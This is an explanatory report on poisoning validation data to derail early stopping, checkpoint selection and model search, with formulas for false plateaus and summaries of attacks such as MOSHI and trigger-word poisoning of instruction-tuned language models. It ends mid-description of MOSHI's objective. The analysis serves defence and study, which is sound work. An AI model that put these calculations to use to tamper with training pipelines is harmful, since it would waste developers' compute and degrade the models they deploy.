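# Attacks on validation data: how a few manipulated samples change a model's training, and how to detect and withstand them

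## What validation data decides, and who can change it

Validation poisoning is an attack in which someone alters the data that developers use to decide when to stop training a model and which version to keep. The attacker leaves the training data alone, so the harm comes when developers stop training too early or too late, or pick the wrong model. Researchers have studied tampering with training data for much longer and in far more detail, and have done few direct experiments on validation data.

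### Training, validation and test sets

In supervised learning, a model learns from labeled samples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. A neural network stores what it learns in a large set of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the sample's label. The loss on a sample is about 0.05 if that probability is 0.95 and 4.6 if it is 0.01, and it has no upper limit.

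Developers care about the error on inputs the model has not seen. Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues (2025), in *Moshi Moshi?*, a paper that presents an attack on model selection, define this true error as the probability that the model mislabels a random draw from the source of the data. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the whole source. Low loss on the training samples is poor evidence, since a large network can simply memorise them. So developers keep some labelled samples out of training and average the loss over those:

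validation loss of model h = (1/n) × the sum of loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n held-out samples

The model learns its weights from the training set. Developers use held-out samples, the validation set, to decide when to stop training and which model to keep. They use the test set only to estimate the finished model's performance, and no decision should depend on it.

*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) involves no attacker, but it shows how small a validation set can be. The study compared ways of using validation data on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. One of the tables, Spambase, holds 4,601 emails. The researchers split each table into ten parts, used each part in turn as the test set, and took 15% of the remainder for validation. For Spambase, that gives about 460 test emails, 620 validation emails and 3,520 training emails. An attacker who controls 1%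 of that validation set controls about six emails.

### One training run, decision by decision

Training proceeds in epochs, each one a pass through the training set. After every epoch, the training program can save a copy of the model's current weights, called a checkpoint, and compute the checkpoint's score on the validation set.

First, the validation score determines when training ends. Under early stopping, the program halts once the score has not improved for a fixed number of epochs, called the patience. Suppose the lowest validation loss so far comes at epoch 140 and the patience is 20, the value Apicella and colleagues used. If no epoch from 141 to 160 has a lower loss, training ends at epoch 160 (a tie does not count as an improvement). Even a slightly lower loss at epoch 159 restarts the count and moves the earliest possible end to epoch 179. Their tabular runs had a ceiling of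 20,000 epochs, so the rule as they define it could end a run anywhere from epoch 21 to epoch 20,000, depending only on the sequence of validation scores.

Validation scores also determine which checkpoint is kept. Early stopping normally keeps the best-scoring checkpoint so far, epoch 140 in the example, rather than the last one. A developer can also let training run its full length and choose afterwards, which Apicella and colleagues call post-hoc selection. They measured how much test performance each method lost compared with the best checkpoint of the full run. In post-hoc selection, choosing by the metric the developers cared about, such as accuracy, often did as well as choosing by validation loss, or better. When the same criterion also decided when to stop training, the ranking of the criteria changed, and choosing by the metric could lose more test performance.

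A developer who discovers manipulated samples after a full run with every checkpoint saved can clean the validation set and choose a checkpoint again. If early stopping ended the run, the later checkpoints do not exist, so the developer can only fix the problem by training more.

The validation score often determines the learning rate too, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Large steps make quick progress at first and then overshoot, so many training scripts cut the rate, commonly to a tenth, when the validation loss has stayed flat for some number of epochs. PyTorch, a widely used software library, provides this as ReduceLROnPlateau. If the cut comes too early, the model takes small steps while it still has far to go. If it comes too late, the run wastes epochs. Because the validation data determine when the cut happens, they affect the weights the run ends with. Apicella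 and colleagues held the rate at 0.01 throughout their tabular runs, so those results don't include this effect.

All of this happens within a single run, but developers usually do many runs to choose the hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the number of layers, their width and the initial learning rate. Grid search trains one model for every combination of a few values of each and selects the model with the lowest validation loss. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Petrucci and colleagues combined ten depths, three widths and six learning rates, which makes 180 models. If each run also uses the same validation set to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep, that set determines 180 stopping points, 180 checkpoints and the final choice of model. Some search methods rely on validation data even more. Successive halving trains many candidates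 briefly, drops the half with the worse validation scores and trains the rest for longer, so a few bad scores can eliminate a good candidate early in its training.

In hold-out validation, the developer scores every candidate on the same fixed validation set. The main alternative is k-fold cross-validation, in which the developer divides the data into k parts, trains k times with a different part held out each time, and averages the k scores. With ten folds, every sample is used once for validation and nine times for training, so tampering with a sample also poisons the training data of nine of the ten models. An attack confined to validation data therefore needs a fixed hold-out set, which is the case Petrucci and colleagues study.

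### How it differs from poisoning the training set

Validation poisoning means altering, adding or replacing validation samples to change a decision that depends on them. The manipulated fraction, ε, is the share of the validation set that the attacker controls. Training-set poisoning instead alters the samples from which the model learns its weights. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides it into three kinds. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the overall error rate, targeted poisoning causes errors on particular samples, and backdoor poisoning teaches the model to give the attacker's answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern.

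Someone who controls only the validation set cannot do that. Every candidate model has learned from clean data, so the most the attacker can do is make the developers choose the worst candidate. (With early stopping or a plateau rule, the attacker also influences how long the model trains and the size of its steps, but it still learns only from clean data.) The possible damage therefore depends a good deal on the candidates. A team can lose little accuracy if all its candidates are decent, but it could lose a lot if its grid includes a few hopeless settings, such as a learning rate that is far too high.

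Petrucci and colleagues also argue that the attack is hard to notice, because training shows no anomaly and the selected model's loss stays close to that of the model that would have been selected using genuine validation data. The first claim is sound when selection happens after training, but the second cannot hold for every goal an attacker might have. In one version of their attack, the attacker tries to make the victim select the model with the highest loss on genuine validation data, and a clean test set should expose such a model. The second claim fits better when the attacker wants a model that is accurate but slow.

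The word "adversarial" can refer to a defence or an attack. Adversarial training usually means a defence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as adding attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data so that the finished model resists such inputs. It usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. In this report, adversarial data are samples that an attacker has altered, relabelled or generated, and "manipulated samples" is the less ambiguous name. A team that trains adversarially may put attacked inputs into its own validation set to measure resistance, but those do not count as manipulated samples because the team chose them and knows which they are.

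### Who can reach the validation set

In the threat model of Petrucci and colleagues, the attacker can read and change the validation set, and can read the training set but not change it. The attacker cannot change the code, the loss or the selection rule. They name three ways to get this access: through public datasets, through data that clients supply to a training service, or as a dishonest service provider. They do not discuss annotators or insiders, who clearly have access too. The table below lists what each party can see and change. Most of its entries are inferred from the party's role, not from experiments.

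| Who | What they can see | What they can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a public dataset with fixed splits | All the data, but not the models users will try, though popular architectures are easy to guess | Any sample or label in any split, before anyone downloads it |
| Client of a training service | Its own data and the service's advertised model types; trained weights only if the service hands them over | Everything it uploads, but the validation set alone only if clients may fix the split |
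| Dishonest service provider | The data, the candidate architectures and the trained weights | The validation set, and usually the training data and code too |
| Annotator | The samples assigned for labelling, and normally no models | The labels of those samples |
| Insider on the development team | Potentially everything, including validation scores epoch by epoch | Whatever the storage permissions allow |

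Public datasets are the most open of these routes. The websites Hugging Face and Kaggle host many that are already split into training, validation and test sets so that different groups can compare results. Some of these datasets have been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. Because the split is fixed, an attacker also knows which samples people will use to select their models.

It is less obvious why a client would sabotage a model it is paying for. The client might do so because the provider bears the computing cost. Or a third party might tamper with the data before the client uploads them, making the client a victim too.

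A dishonest provider that controls the whole process has little need to tamper with the validation set, but Petrucci and colleagues describe a case where it might. The provider supplies a tampered validation set, and the client uses it to choose a model. The client ends up picking one that is just as accurate but uses more energy, which the client then pays for. Because the client made the choice itself, it has no reason to be suspicious. Cinà and colleagues point out that a client who outsources training can still check the model's accuracy on a separate validation set. That check is useful only if the provider has never been able to change the set.

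If the developers split the data after labelling, a malicious annotator cannot tell which samples will land in the validation set, and false labels will end up in the training set too. Some attackers control samples but not labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit files to a shared platform and antivirus signatures supply the labels. If a company drew its validation set from recent submissions, attackers could get their own files into it.

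How much the attacker knows about the models matters as much as access to the data, but sources define the levels of knowledge differently. Petrucci and colleagues test a "white-box" attacker, who has the trained candidate models, including their weights, and a "black-box" attacker, who knows the architectures and the training data but not the weights. The black-box attacker trains substitute models and relies on the manipulated samples also working against the real models. The NIST taxonomy uses "black-box" for attackers with minimal or no knowledge, and calls an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights "gray-box". Even the weaker attacker in these experiments therefore knows more than the publisher of a public dataset normally would, and that attacker's success rates can't be assumed to apply to the publisher without further evidence.

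### What an attacker might want

One aim of an attack is an undertrained model. Training ends early, or the developers keep an early checkpoint, before the model has learned all it could from the data. Another aim is an overtrained model. Training continues past the best point, and the developers keep a late checkpoint that has begun to fit chance patterns in the training set. Petrucci and colleagues treat the two as one aim, poor generalisation. They score each candidate by its loss on genuine validation data, and the attack favours the one with the highest loss, whatever the cause.

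An attacker may also want to cost somebody money. A prolonged training run does this even if the developers end up with a good checkpoint, and a slow or power-hungry model does it every time anyone uses it. Petrucci and colleagues studied the second kind of cost by measuring the time a model takes to process its inputs, its energy use as estimated with a hardware simulator, and the number of non-zero activations inside the network, which tracks energy use. Their experiments do not cover the cost of longer training. Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks as attacks made by sending queries to a deployed model, but poisoned validation data could impose similar costs without the attacker sending any queries.

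These aims are all indiscriminate in the sense of Cinà and colleagues, because a selection rule accepts or rejects whole models. An attacker could conceivably aim more narrowly by relabeling the validation samples of one class as another, so that a checkpoint that confuses those two classes scores better than it should. Petrucci and colleagues did not test such an attack.

### Where the taxonomies leave it

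Surveys of poisoning deal almost entirely with the training set. Cinà and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers from about 15 years, all on poisoned training data, and their notation defines the validation set as clean samples. The NIST taxonomy of March 2025, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists six attacker capabilities against predictive models: control of training data, control of the model, control of testing data, control of source code, query access, and a restriction on control over labels. Control of validation data is not on the list, and "testing data" refers to inputs at deployment. The taxonomy defines data poisoning as control over part of the training data, and mentions validation as a step that usually comes before deployment. Its glossary defines poisoning attacks more broadly, as interference with a model during its training stage, which would include validation poisoning.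 The omission is not evidence that the threat is small, since *Moshi Moshi?*, which claims to be the first attack on model selection, also dates from 2025.

Vassilev and colleagues note that indiscriminate poisoning of a training set usually shows up when developers monitor accuracy and similar metrics. They also describe RONI, a cleaning method that excludes a training sample if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. Both defenses need honest samples for measuring accuracy. If an attacker has altered the validation set used for this, RONI could throw out good training samples and keep bad ones.

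## Calculating how far a few samples can shorten or prolong training

An attacker who controls 10 of 1,000 validation samples controls 1% of the weight in the average that early stopping depends on. With cross-entropy loss, that can be enough to end a run while the model is still improving, because the loss on a single sample has no upper limit. With accuracy, the same ten samples can have much less effect. These calculations show that an attack is possible, but how often it would succeed remains an open question, because there seems to be no published experiment that attacks early stopping through validation data alone.

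### The condition for a false plateau

Let C(t) be the mean loss on the genuine validation samples after epoch t, and M(t) the mean loss on the manipulated ones. The developers see only the weighted average of the two:

V(t) = (1 − ε) × C(t) + ε × M(t)

Suppose the lowest observed loss so far came at epoch s, and the model is still getting better, so C keeps falling. Early stopping with a patience of P epochs ends the run if V does not drop below V(s) in any of the next P epochs. Rearranging the formula shows when that happens. For every k from 1 to P, we need

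M(s + k) − M(s) ≥ ((1 − ε) / ε) × (C(s) − C(s + k))

The loss on the manipulated samples must have risen since epoch s by at least (1 − ε)/ε times the fall in loss on the genuine samples. Exact equality is enough, because a tie does not count as an improvement. The result is a false plateau, in which the observed loss is flat or rising although the model is improving on genuine data.

If 10 of 1,000 validation samples are manipulated, ε is 0.01 and the ratio (1 − ε)/ε is 99. With the clean loss falling by 0.005 per epoch and a patience of 5, the manipulated loss has to be up by 0.495 after one epoch, 0.99 after two, and 2.475 after five. A jump of 2.475 in the first epoch works just as well as a steady climb, provided it lasts until the fifth. When cross-entropy rises by 2.475, the probability the model gives to the sample's label drops by a factor of about 12, for instance from 12% to 1%.

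The same condition makes it very hard to stop a run near its beginning. In the first few epochs the clean loss might fall by 0.1 per epoch, and the loss on each of ten manipulated samples would have to rise by 9.9 per epoch to hide it. A false plateau becomes feasible once progress has slowed, so the attacker prevents only the slow improvement that was still to come. If the run in the example would have continued at the same pace for another 40 epochs, stopping it forgoes a 0.2 reduction in loss.

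If the model is equally wrong about the manipulated samples at every epoch, M is constant, so the whole curve shifts but its lowest point stays at the same epoch. For example, ten samples with a loss of 10 at every epoch add 0.1 to the observed loss. A developer might notice that the loss looks high, but training would stop at the same epoch and keep the same checkpoint. An attacker therefore gains nothing by adding samples such as blank images with arbitrary labels, unless the model's loss on them changes at the right time during training.

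Many training programs also have a minimum-improvement threshold, δ. An epoch counts as an improvement only if the observed loss falls more than δ below the best value so far. The attacker then has to hide only the part of the improvement that exceeds δ, and the required rise becomes

((1 − ε) × (C(s) − C(s + k)) − δ) / ε

The threshold lowers the bar by δ/ε, which is a lot when ε is small. With δ = 0.01, the ten samples in the example need a rise of 1.475 by the fifth epoch instead of 2.475, and they need no rise at all in the first two epochs. Developers use such thresholds to avoid chasing tiny improvements, but here the threshold does part of the attacker's work. (A constant M can also matter slightly once there is a threshold, because it scales every genuine improvement down by the factor 1 − ε. At 1% that tips only borderline cases.)

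The example ignores the noise in real validation curves. Noise can help the attacker, since the rule compares each epoch with the best one so far. If epoch s scores 0.01 below the trend, the manipulated samples need to contribute one unit less of rise. Noise can also ruin the attack, because the count restarts if a single epoch inside the window reaches a new best score by chance.

### Why the loss on a mislabelled sample climbs

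The simplest manipulated sample is a genuine input with a false label. For a model with two classes, let the margin m be the score it gives the input's true class minus the score it gives the other class. With the correct label the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^−m), and with the false label it is ln(1 + e^m), which is nearly equal to m once m exceeds 2 or 3. Suppose the margin grows from 3 to 6 as the model becomes more confident. The loss on a correctly labelled copy falls from 0.049 to 0.002, while the loss on a mislabelled copy rises from 3.05 to 6.00. One mislabelled sample therefore cancels the improvement on about 64 correctly labelled ones.

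*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) explains why the margin keeps growing after the model already classifies the training samples correctly. It does so for logistic regression, the simplest classifier trained with cross-entropy. If a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, larger weights in the same direction always reduce the loss further. No finite set of weights minimises it, so gradient descent keeps enlarging them indefinitely. The direction of the weights converges to the boundary with the widest possible margin, and their size grows in proportion to log t, where t is the number of steps. The training loss falls like 1/t, but the loss on any validation sample on the wrong side of the boundary grows like log t, so one such sample is enough to make the validation loss rise eventually. Soudry and colleagues point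 out that further training can still help at that stage, because the boundary is still improving.

A mislabelled sample is always on the wrong side of a good boundary. Combining the two rates gives a rough idea of what crude label flipping could achieve. Suppose the clean validation loss falls like c/t, as the training loss does, and the mislabelled loss grows like a × ln t. The observed loss then has its lowest point at

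t = ((1 − ε) / ε) × (c / a)

Without the mislabelled samples, the loss in this model would never stop falling. With c and a both equal to 2 and t counted in epochs, the loss reaches its minimum at epoch 99 if 1% of labels are flipped, at epoch 49 if 2% are, and at epoch 19 if 5% are. The constant a is larger for inputs far from the boundary, so the attacker does best by flipping the labels of the samples the classifier gets right with the most confidence.

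The damage is small, though. At the observed minimum the clean loss is c/t, which is only 0.02 with 1% of labels flipped and 0.11 with 5%. In this model, ten crude flips out of a thousand therefore raise the victim's loss by at most 0.02. The mislabelled loss also rises more slowly over time, at about a/t per epoch. At epoch 50 it rises by only 0.04 per epoch, far below the 0.5 in the worked example. To reach 0.5, an attacker would need samples on which the model's predictions change quickly, and would need to know roughly when that change happens. These results hold for a linear classifier on separable data, and deep networks may behave differently.

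Still, something similar does happen in deep networks, even without an attacker. *Learning from few examples* (2022) describes networks that classify a person's sex from a retinal image. Their validation cross-entropy rose for most of the epochs before levelling off, while validation accuracy improved, as did the AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). The study links the rising loss to a few confident wrong decisions. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) reports a milder case on a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13. Accuracy fell only from 74.8% at epoch 6 to 73.6% at epoch 9, although training loss fell by more than 60% over those three epochs. This paper also attributes the rising loss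 to excessive confidence in wrong predictions.

Samples that a network gets confidently wrong also tend to stay wrong. *Mixing between the Cross Entropy and the Expectation Loss Terms* (2021) tested an image classifier trained with cross-entropy on 10,000 images. At epoch 70, the classifier got 2,623 of them wrong while giving the true class a probability below 0.2. By epoch 90, it got only 88 of those (3.4%) right, compared with 38% of the 611 misclassified images for which it had given the true class a higher probability. A good model also gives a flipped label a low probability, so the loss on that sample is unlikely to come down again by itself.

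These three studies used ordinary data. They support the assumption that a few samples can push up the average loss while the model gets no worse, but they don't show that an attacker can time the rise well enough to trigger early stopping at a chosen epoch.

### If the developers watch accuracy instead

Accuracy counts each sample as right or wrong, so no sample can weigh more than any other. A is the accuracy on the untouched samples, and B is the accuracy on the manipulated ones, measured against their false labels. As before, B must fall by at least (1 − ε)/ε times the gain in A to hide that gain. B cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points, so the attacker can hide a gain in A of at most ε/(1 − ε). If 10 of 1,000 samples are manipulated, that limit is 10/990, or about one percentage point.

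Even that requires the model to predict all ten false labels at the start of the window and none of them afterwards. Ordinary flipped labels don't produce this change, because a decent model will have been predicting other labels for a long time already. The attacker would need samples that half-trained models get wrong in a predictable way. If early checkpoints tend to classify a certain wolf as a dog, then labelling that wolf "dog" causes their prediction to be scored as correct and the later checkpoints' prediction of "wolf" to be scored as wrong.

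The table compares the two scores for a validation set of 1,000 samples. The middle column uses the earlier example, in which the clean loss falls by 0.025 over five epochs.

| Manipulated samples | Rise in their mean loss needed to hide the fall | Largest accuracy gain they can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.0 points |
| 50 | 0.5 | 5.3 points |
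| 100 | 0.2 | 11.1 points |

A single sample could in principle offset the fall in loss on the other 999, but the probability the model gives its label would have to drop by a factor of about 70 billion. Some programs clip probabilities before taking the logarithm. If the lowest value allowed is one in ten million, the loss on a sample cannot exceed 16.1, so one sample can no longer offset the fall, although five still can.

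Accuracy is a poor stopping signal even without an attacker. It changes in steps of one sample, so epochs often tie, and late in training it often stays flat while the loss keeps falling. If the model classifies one more validation sample correctly each epoch, five well-chosen manipulated samples can hide that gain for five epochs, which is enough to stop training when the patience is five.

Apicella and colleagues report the 95th percentile of the ordinary shortfall from each run's best checkpoint, which one run in twenty exceeds. For tabular networks trained with cross-entropy and judged by test accuracy, it was 10.4% when training ran to the end and validation accuracy chose the checkpoint, and 19.8% when validation accuracy also decided when to stop. With cross-entropy as the validation score, the figures were 12.5% and 17.1%. Using validation accuracy therefore limits the effect of a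 manipulated sample, but developers who use it to decide when to stop may lose more by chance than an attacker with ten samples could make them lose. A score that limits each sample's influence but is less coarse than accuracy might avoid both problems.

### Keeping a run going too long

To prolong training, the attacker has to do the reverse. The model has passed its best point and the clean loss C is rising, but the observed loss must keep reaching new lows, at least once in every patience window. Each new low requires

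fall in M > ((1 − ε) / ε) × (rise in C)

where both changes count from the previous best epoch. The ratio is the same, but there is an important difference. The loss on a manipulated sample can rise without limit, but it cannot fall below zero. Everything the attacker can achieve therefore depends on how high M is when the clean loss reaches its minimum. If it is M₀ at that point, the kept checkpoint can be worse than the best one by at most M₀ × ε/(1 − ε) in clean loss. For ten samples in a thousand with M₀ = 5, that is about 0.05.

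Copies of training samples are the natural choice for prolonging training. In the validation set, their loss follows the training loss, which keeps falling as the network memorises its training data. The attacker must be able to read the training set, which the threat model of Petrucci and colleagues allows.

Copies of ordinary training samples have little effect, however, because the model already fits most of the training set fairly well by the time the clean loss starts to rise. Suppose the copies have a loss of 0.4 at that point, falling by 0.05 per epoch, while the clean loss rises by 0.005 per epoch. In a validation set of 1,000 samples, ten copies lower the observed loss by 0.0005 per epoch, while the genuine samples raise it by about ten times as much. To keep the observed loss falling, the copies would have to make up more than 9% of the set, or at least 91 samples.

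Mislabelled training samples are far more useful to the attacker. Most large datasets contain some by accident, and the attacker can copy them into the validation data with their wrong labels. *CTRL* (2022) finds label errors using the difference between the loss curves of correctly and incorrectly labelled training samples. The average loss on the mislabelled samples stayed roughly constant for a long time before the model started learning them. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) also observes that networks memorise wrong labels later than correct ones, and hypothesises that overfitting begins when this memorisation becomes dominant. If so, the timing suits the attacker very well, because the loss on the copies starts to fall at about the time the loss on the genuine validation samples starts to rise.

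Suppose ten such copies have a loss of 5 when the clean loss reaches its minimum, and their loss then falls by 0.5 per epoch while the clean loss rises by 0.005. The observed loss reaches a new low in each of the next ten epochs. With a patience of 5, the run lasts 15 epochs past the best point, and the developers keep a checkpoint from ten epochs too late, with a clean loss 0.05 above the minimum. The attack is therefore fairly effective at wasting computing time but harms the model only mildly.

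Memorisation can lower a wrongly labelled sample's loss to about that of a typical clean sample. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, put 100 wrongly labelled samples into a training set and tried to find them again by their high loss. With a model trained for two epochs, they caught half of the poisoned samples by removing the 6.3% of the training set with the highest loss. With a model trained for six epochs, they would have had to remove 53.2% to catch half, because a typical poisoned sample then had about the same loss as a typical clean one. A copy of such a sample in the validation set would have gone from one of the highest losses to an average one between the second and sixth epochs. The study included no such copies, and no source cited here tests duplicates as an attack on early stopping.

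A minimum-improvement threshold δ counters this attack because tiny new lows no longer restart the count. In the example with ten copies, the observed loss falls by only 0.00005 per epoch, so almost any threshold would end the run on time. But a larger δ also makes a false plateau easier to produce, so developers can't choose δ to defend against both attacks.

### Learning-rate cuts and choices between models

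A schedule that cuts the learning rate on a plateau applies the same test as early stopping, but with its own patience, so an attacker can use the same condition to work out how to trigger a cut. The schedule is often the easier target because its patience is usually shorter. Suppose the schedule cuts the rate after 5 flat epochs and early stopping ends the run after 20. With a clean improvement of 0.005 per epoch, ten samples need a rise of about 2.5 to force the cut and 9.9 to end the run.

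After the cut, the model usually improves more slowly, sometimes after a brief quick gain, and slower improvement is easier to hide. If the clean loss now falls by only 0.0005 per epoch, a rise of 0.05 per epoch in the manipulated loss is enough to create the next false plateau. The smaller steps also slow the growth of the manipulated loss, so one false cut doesn't necessarily lead to another. But the schedule never raises the learning rate again, and three false cuts that each divide it by ten leave it at a thousandth of its starting value. An attacker who delays the cuts by adding samples whose loss keeps falling does less harm.

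By default, PyTorch's ReduceLROnPlateau counts a drop in loss as an improvement only if it exceeds 0.01% of the best loss so far. The required improvement therefore depends on the level of the loss curve, not just its shape, so even samples with a constant loss raise it. This effect is negligible at the default setting but larger if a developer sets the threshold to 1%. If the clean loss is about 0.3, ten samples with a constant loss of 10 then raise the required improvement from 0.003 to about 0.004.

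The choice between two finished models needs no time window. Let model 1 be better on genuine data, with clean loss C₁, and let the attacker prefer model 2, with the higher clean loss C₂. Model 2 wins if

M₁ − M₂ > ((1 − ε) / ε) × (C₂ − C₁)

If model 1 leads model 2 by 0.02 in mean loss, ten samples in a thousand overturn the result when their mean loss is at least 2 higher under model 1 than under model 2. At a difference of 2, model 1 gives their labels about one seventh of the probability that model 2 does. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run rarely disagree that much on any input, but models with different architectures or learning rates may well do so on many inputs, which an attacker can look for. The selection attack of Petrucci and colleagues exploits such disagreement. If the developers compare models by accuracy, ten samples can overturn a lead of at most about one percentage point.

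Choosing a checkpoint after a full run is the same comparison with many more candidates, and it is much harder to attack than early stopping. To create a false plateau, the manipulated samples have to offset the improvement over one patience window, but to get an early checkpoint selected after a full run, they have to offset all the later improvement. If the clean loss falls by another 0.2 after epoch s, the loss on ten samples has to rise by 19.8, which means the probability the model assigns to their labels has to drop by a factor of about 400 million.

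### What a wrong stopping point has cost

Several studies have measured how much developers lose by stopping training at the wrong epoch. No attacker chose the epoch in any of these studies, but the results give a rough idea of how much damage an attack could do.

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned language models of up to 11 billion parameters on tasks phrased as instructions, adding poisoned samples meant to make the models treat any text that mentions "James Bond" as positive. After ten epochs with 100 such samples, the model mislabelled 92.8% of negative texts containing the name. When the researchers stopped after two epochs, a fifth of the normal length, the figure was 21.4%, but validation accuracy was 4.5% lower. That loss is not catastrophic, though these figures date from 2023 and the models are now old.

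Prolonging training may matter more than shortening it, because someone who has poisoned the training set gains from long training. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had already found this pattern in a sentiment classifier. Ordinary validation accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, while the success of the attack climbed more slowly. They recommended stopping earlier than usual as a moderate defence, but noted that defenders who don't know about the attack cannot measure it and so have no good criterion for how early to stop. They normally stopped training when validation accuracy peaked, so an attacker who could delay that peak by a few epochs would give the poison more time to work. In the instruction-tuning study, the largest changes came after three to six epochs, so even a short delay could make a big difference. Neither paper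 tests poisoning the training set and delaying the peak together.

The largest measured gap between a good and a bad stopping point comes from image classification. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier for 100 epochs on versions of CIFAR-10 whose training images had been slightly altered, or poisoned, to ruin the finished model. With one of the best-known poisons, test accuracy peaked at 57.3% at epoch 8 and ended at 8.2%, which is worse than guessing among the ten classes. For other poisons, the choice of epoch hardly mattered. With one of them, accuracy peaked at 87.1% and ended at 86.9%.

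In the bad case, a genuine validation set would have saved 49 percentage points of accuracy. A few manipulated validation samples couldn't take that benefit away if the developers watch accuracy. Hiding a 49-point drop on the genuine samples requires a gain of at least (1 − ε)/ε times 49 points on the manipulated ones. Because that gain can't exceed 100 points, the attacker would need to control about a third of the validation set. This can happen if the developers split their validation set from the same altered collection. Every sample in it then carries the alterations, and the validation score may keep rising while the model gets worse on ordinary images.

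A bad stopping signal can do a lot of damage even without an attacker. Apicella and colleagues got their worst results when they trained image networks with C-Loss, which has an upper limit, and used cross-entropy to decide when to stop. The 95th percentile of the shortfall in accuracy was 43% when cross-entropy only chose a checkpoint from the full run, and 90% when it also decided when to stop. A shortfall of 90% means that the kept model had a tenth of the best checkpoint's accuracy.

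### What noisy validation labels do to early stopping

The closest evidence on how corrupted validation data affects early stopping comes from research on label noise, where the wrong labels are accidental. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) added artificial label errors to both the training and validation sets of standard image datasets. They stopped training when accuracy on the noisy validation set had not improved for ten epochs, and compared this with stopping on a clean validation set. Across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, stopping on the noisy set did as well as stopping on the clean one, or within the margin of error, in 93% of the settings.

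There is a mathematical reason for this in the simplest case, where every label has the same probability η of being wrong and all wrong classes are equally likely. With c classes, the error rate on noisy labels is

noisy error = clean error × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η

For ten classes and 36% noise, the expected error on the noisy labels is 0.6 times the clean error plus 0.36. The noise makes the error curve flatter and higher but leaves its lowest point at the same checkpoint, because random errors affect every checkpoint in the same way. Manipulated samples whose loss never changes have much the same effect. In a finite validation set this holds only on average, but Toner and Storkey found an almost perfectly linear relationship between noisy and clean accuracy for a network trained on MNIST digits with 36% noise.

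Their experiments also show that stopping on a somewhat unreliable signal can be much better than not stopping. On noisy MNIST with cross-entropy, the network reached 88.4% test accuracy when the noisy validation set decided when to stop and 34.2% when training ran to the end. However, on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, in which some confusions between classes are more likely than others, training to the end beat stopping on a clean validation set under all six loss functions. With one of them, accuracy was 89.6% after full training and 85.4% with early stopping. Even with a clean validation set, a patience of ten can therefore end a run too soon.

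None of these results carry over directly to an attacker. The training set was noisy too, whereas validation poisoning leaves it clean. The experiments also tracked accuracy; with cross-entropy, the mislabelled samples could have gained weight as the networks grew more confident. Toner and Storkey prove that the guarantee for any set of models holds only for uniform random noise. With other kinds of noise, a noisy validation set can favour a bad model. In one of their examples, 42% of the labels were wrong in a systematic way, and selecting on the noisy set gave a decision tree whose accuracy was 18% below the best available. For a neural network on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at nearly the same epoch, which the theory doesn't explain.

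Early stopping fails most clearly when the training and validation sets share the same systematic error. Toner and Storkey give the example of a regression problem in which a small positive number is added to every target value in both sets. The model learns to predict values that are too high, which also lowers its validation error, so no stopping rule based on that set can detect the problem. For classification, they require the noise to be "class-preserving", meaning that the most likely label of any input is still the correct one. On MNIST with asymmetric noise, this condition holds up to a noise rate of 33%. Stopping on noisy labels gave the same results as stopping on clean labels below that rate, but the results diverged at once above it.

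The 33% condition applies to each kind of input separately, so an attacker with only 1% of the validation set can exceed the limit for one kind by concentrating the changes there, where random noise would spread them out. Suppose a validation set of 1,000 animal photographs contains ten wolves, and the attacker relabels all ten as dogs. The overall noise rate is 1%, but for wolves it is 100%. A checkpoint that has learned to tell wolves from dogs now scores up to one percentage point lower than one that has not. Under cross-entropy, the penalty also grows as the model assigns a higher probability to "wolf" for these photographs.

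## What published attacks on validation data have achieved

In the most direct test of validation poisoning so far, Petrucci and colleagues replaced validation samples to make a selection procedure choose worse classifiers. This nearly always worked, but the results are weaker than the abstract suggests. Outside the easiest dataset, the attack had limited success in steering the choice towards slow or power-hungry models. In a later experiment on written instructions for a language model, the attacker needed to poison only 5% of the validation data, but also poisoned some training data. In another experiment, altered validation images changed what an interpretability tool reported about a network without changing the network itself.

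### How MOSHI makes its samples

The attack, which Petrucci and colleagues call MOSHI (for "model selection hijacking"), starts with a hijack metric. This is any property of a model that the attacker can measure and wants to be high, such as processing time. The victim still chooses the candidate with the lowest validation loss, so the attacker needs samples on which candidates with a high hijack metric have a lower loss than the rest.

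To make such samples, the attacker trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to generate samples similar to its training data. The encoder compresses each sample into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the sample from that list. Ordinary training minimises the sum of two terms. The reconstruction loss, R, is high when the rebuilt sample differs from the original. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, K, is high when the encoder's numbers don't follow a standard bell curve. If K is low, the decoder can turn random numbers from that curve into plausible new samples. MOSHI uses a version that also takes a label, so every generated sample has one.

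The attack adds a third term, the hijack cost H, and squares the result:

objective = (R + K − H)²

H = (1/n) × the sum of αᵢ × Lᵢ over the n candidate models

Here Lᵢ is the loss of candidate i on a batch of generated samples, and αᵢ is a fixed weight:

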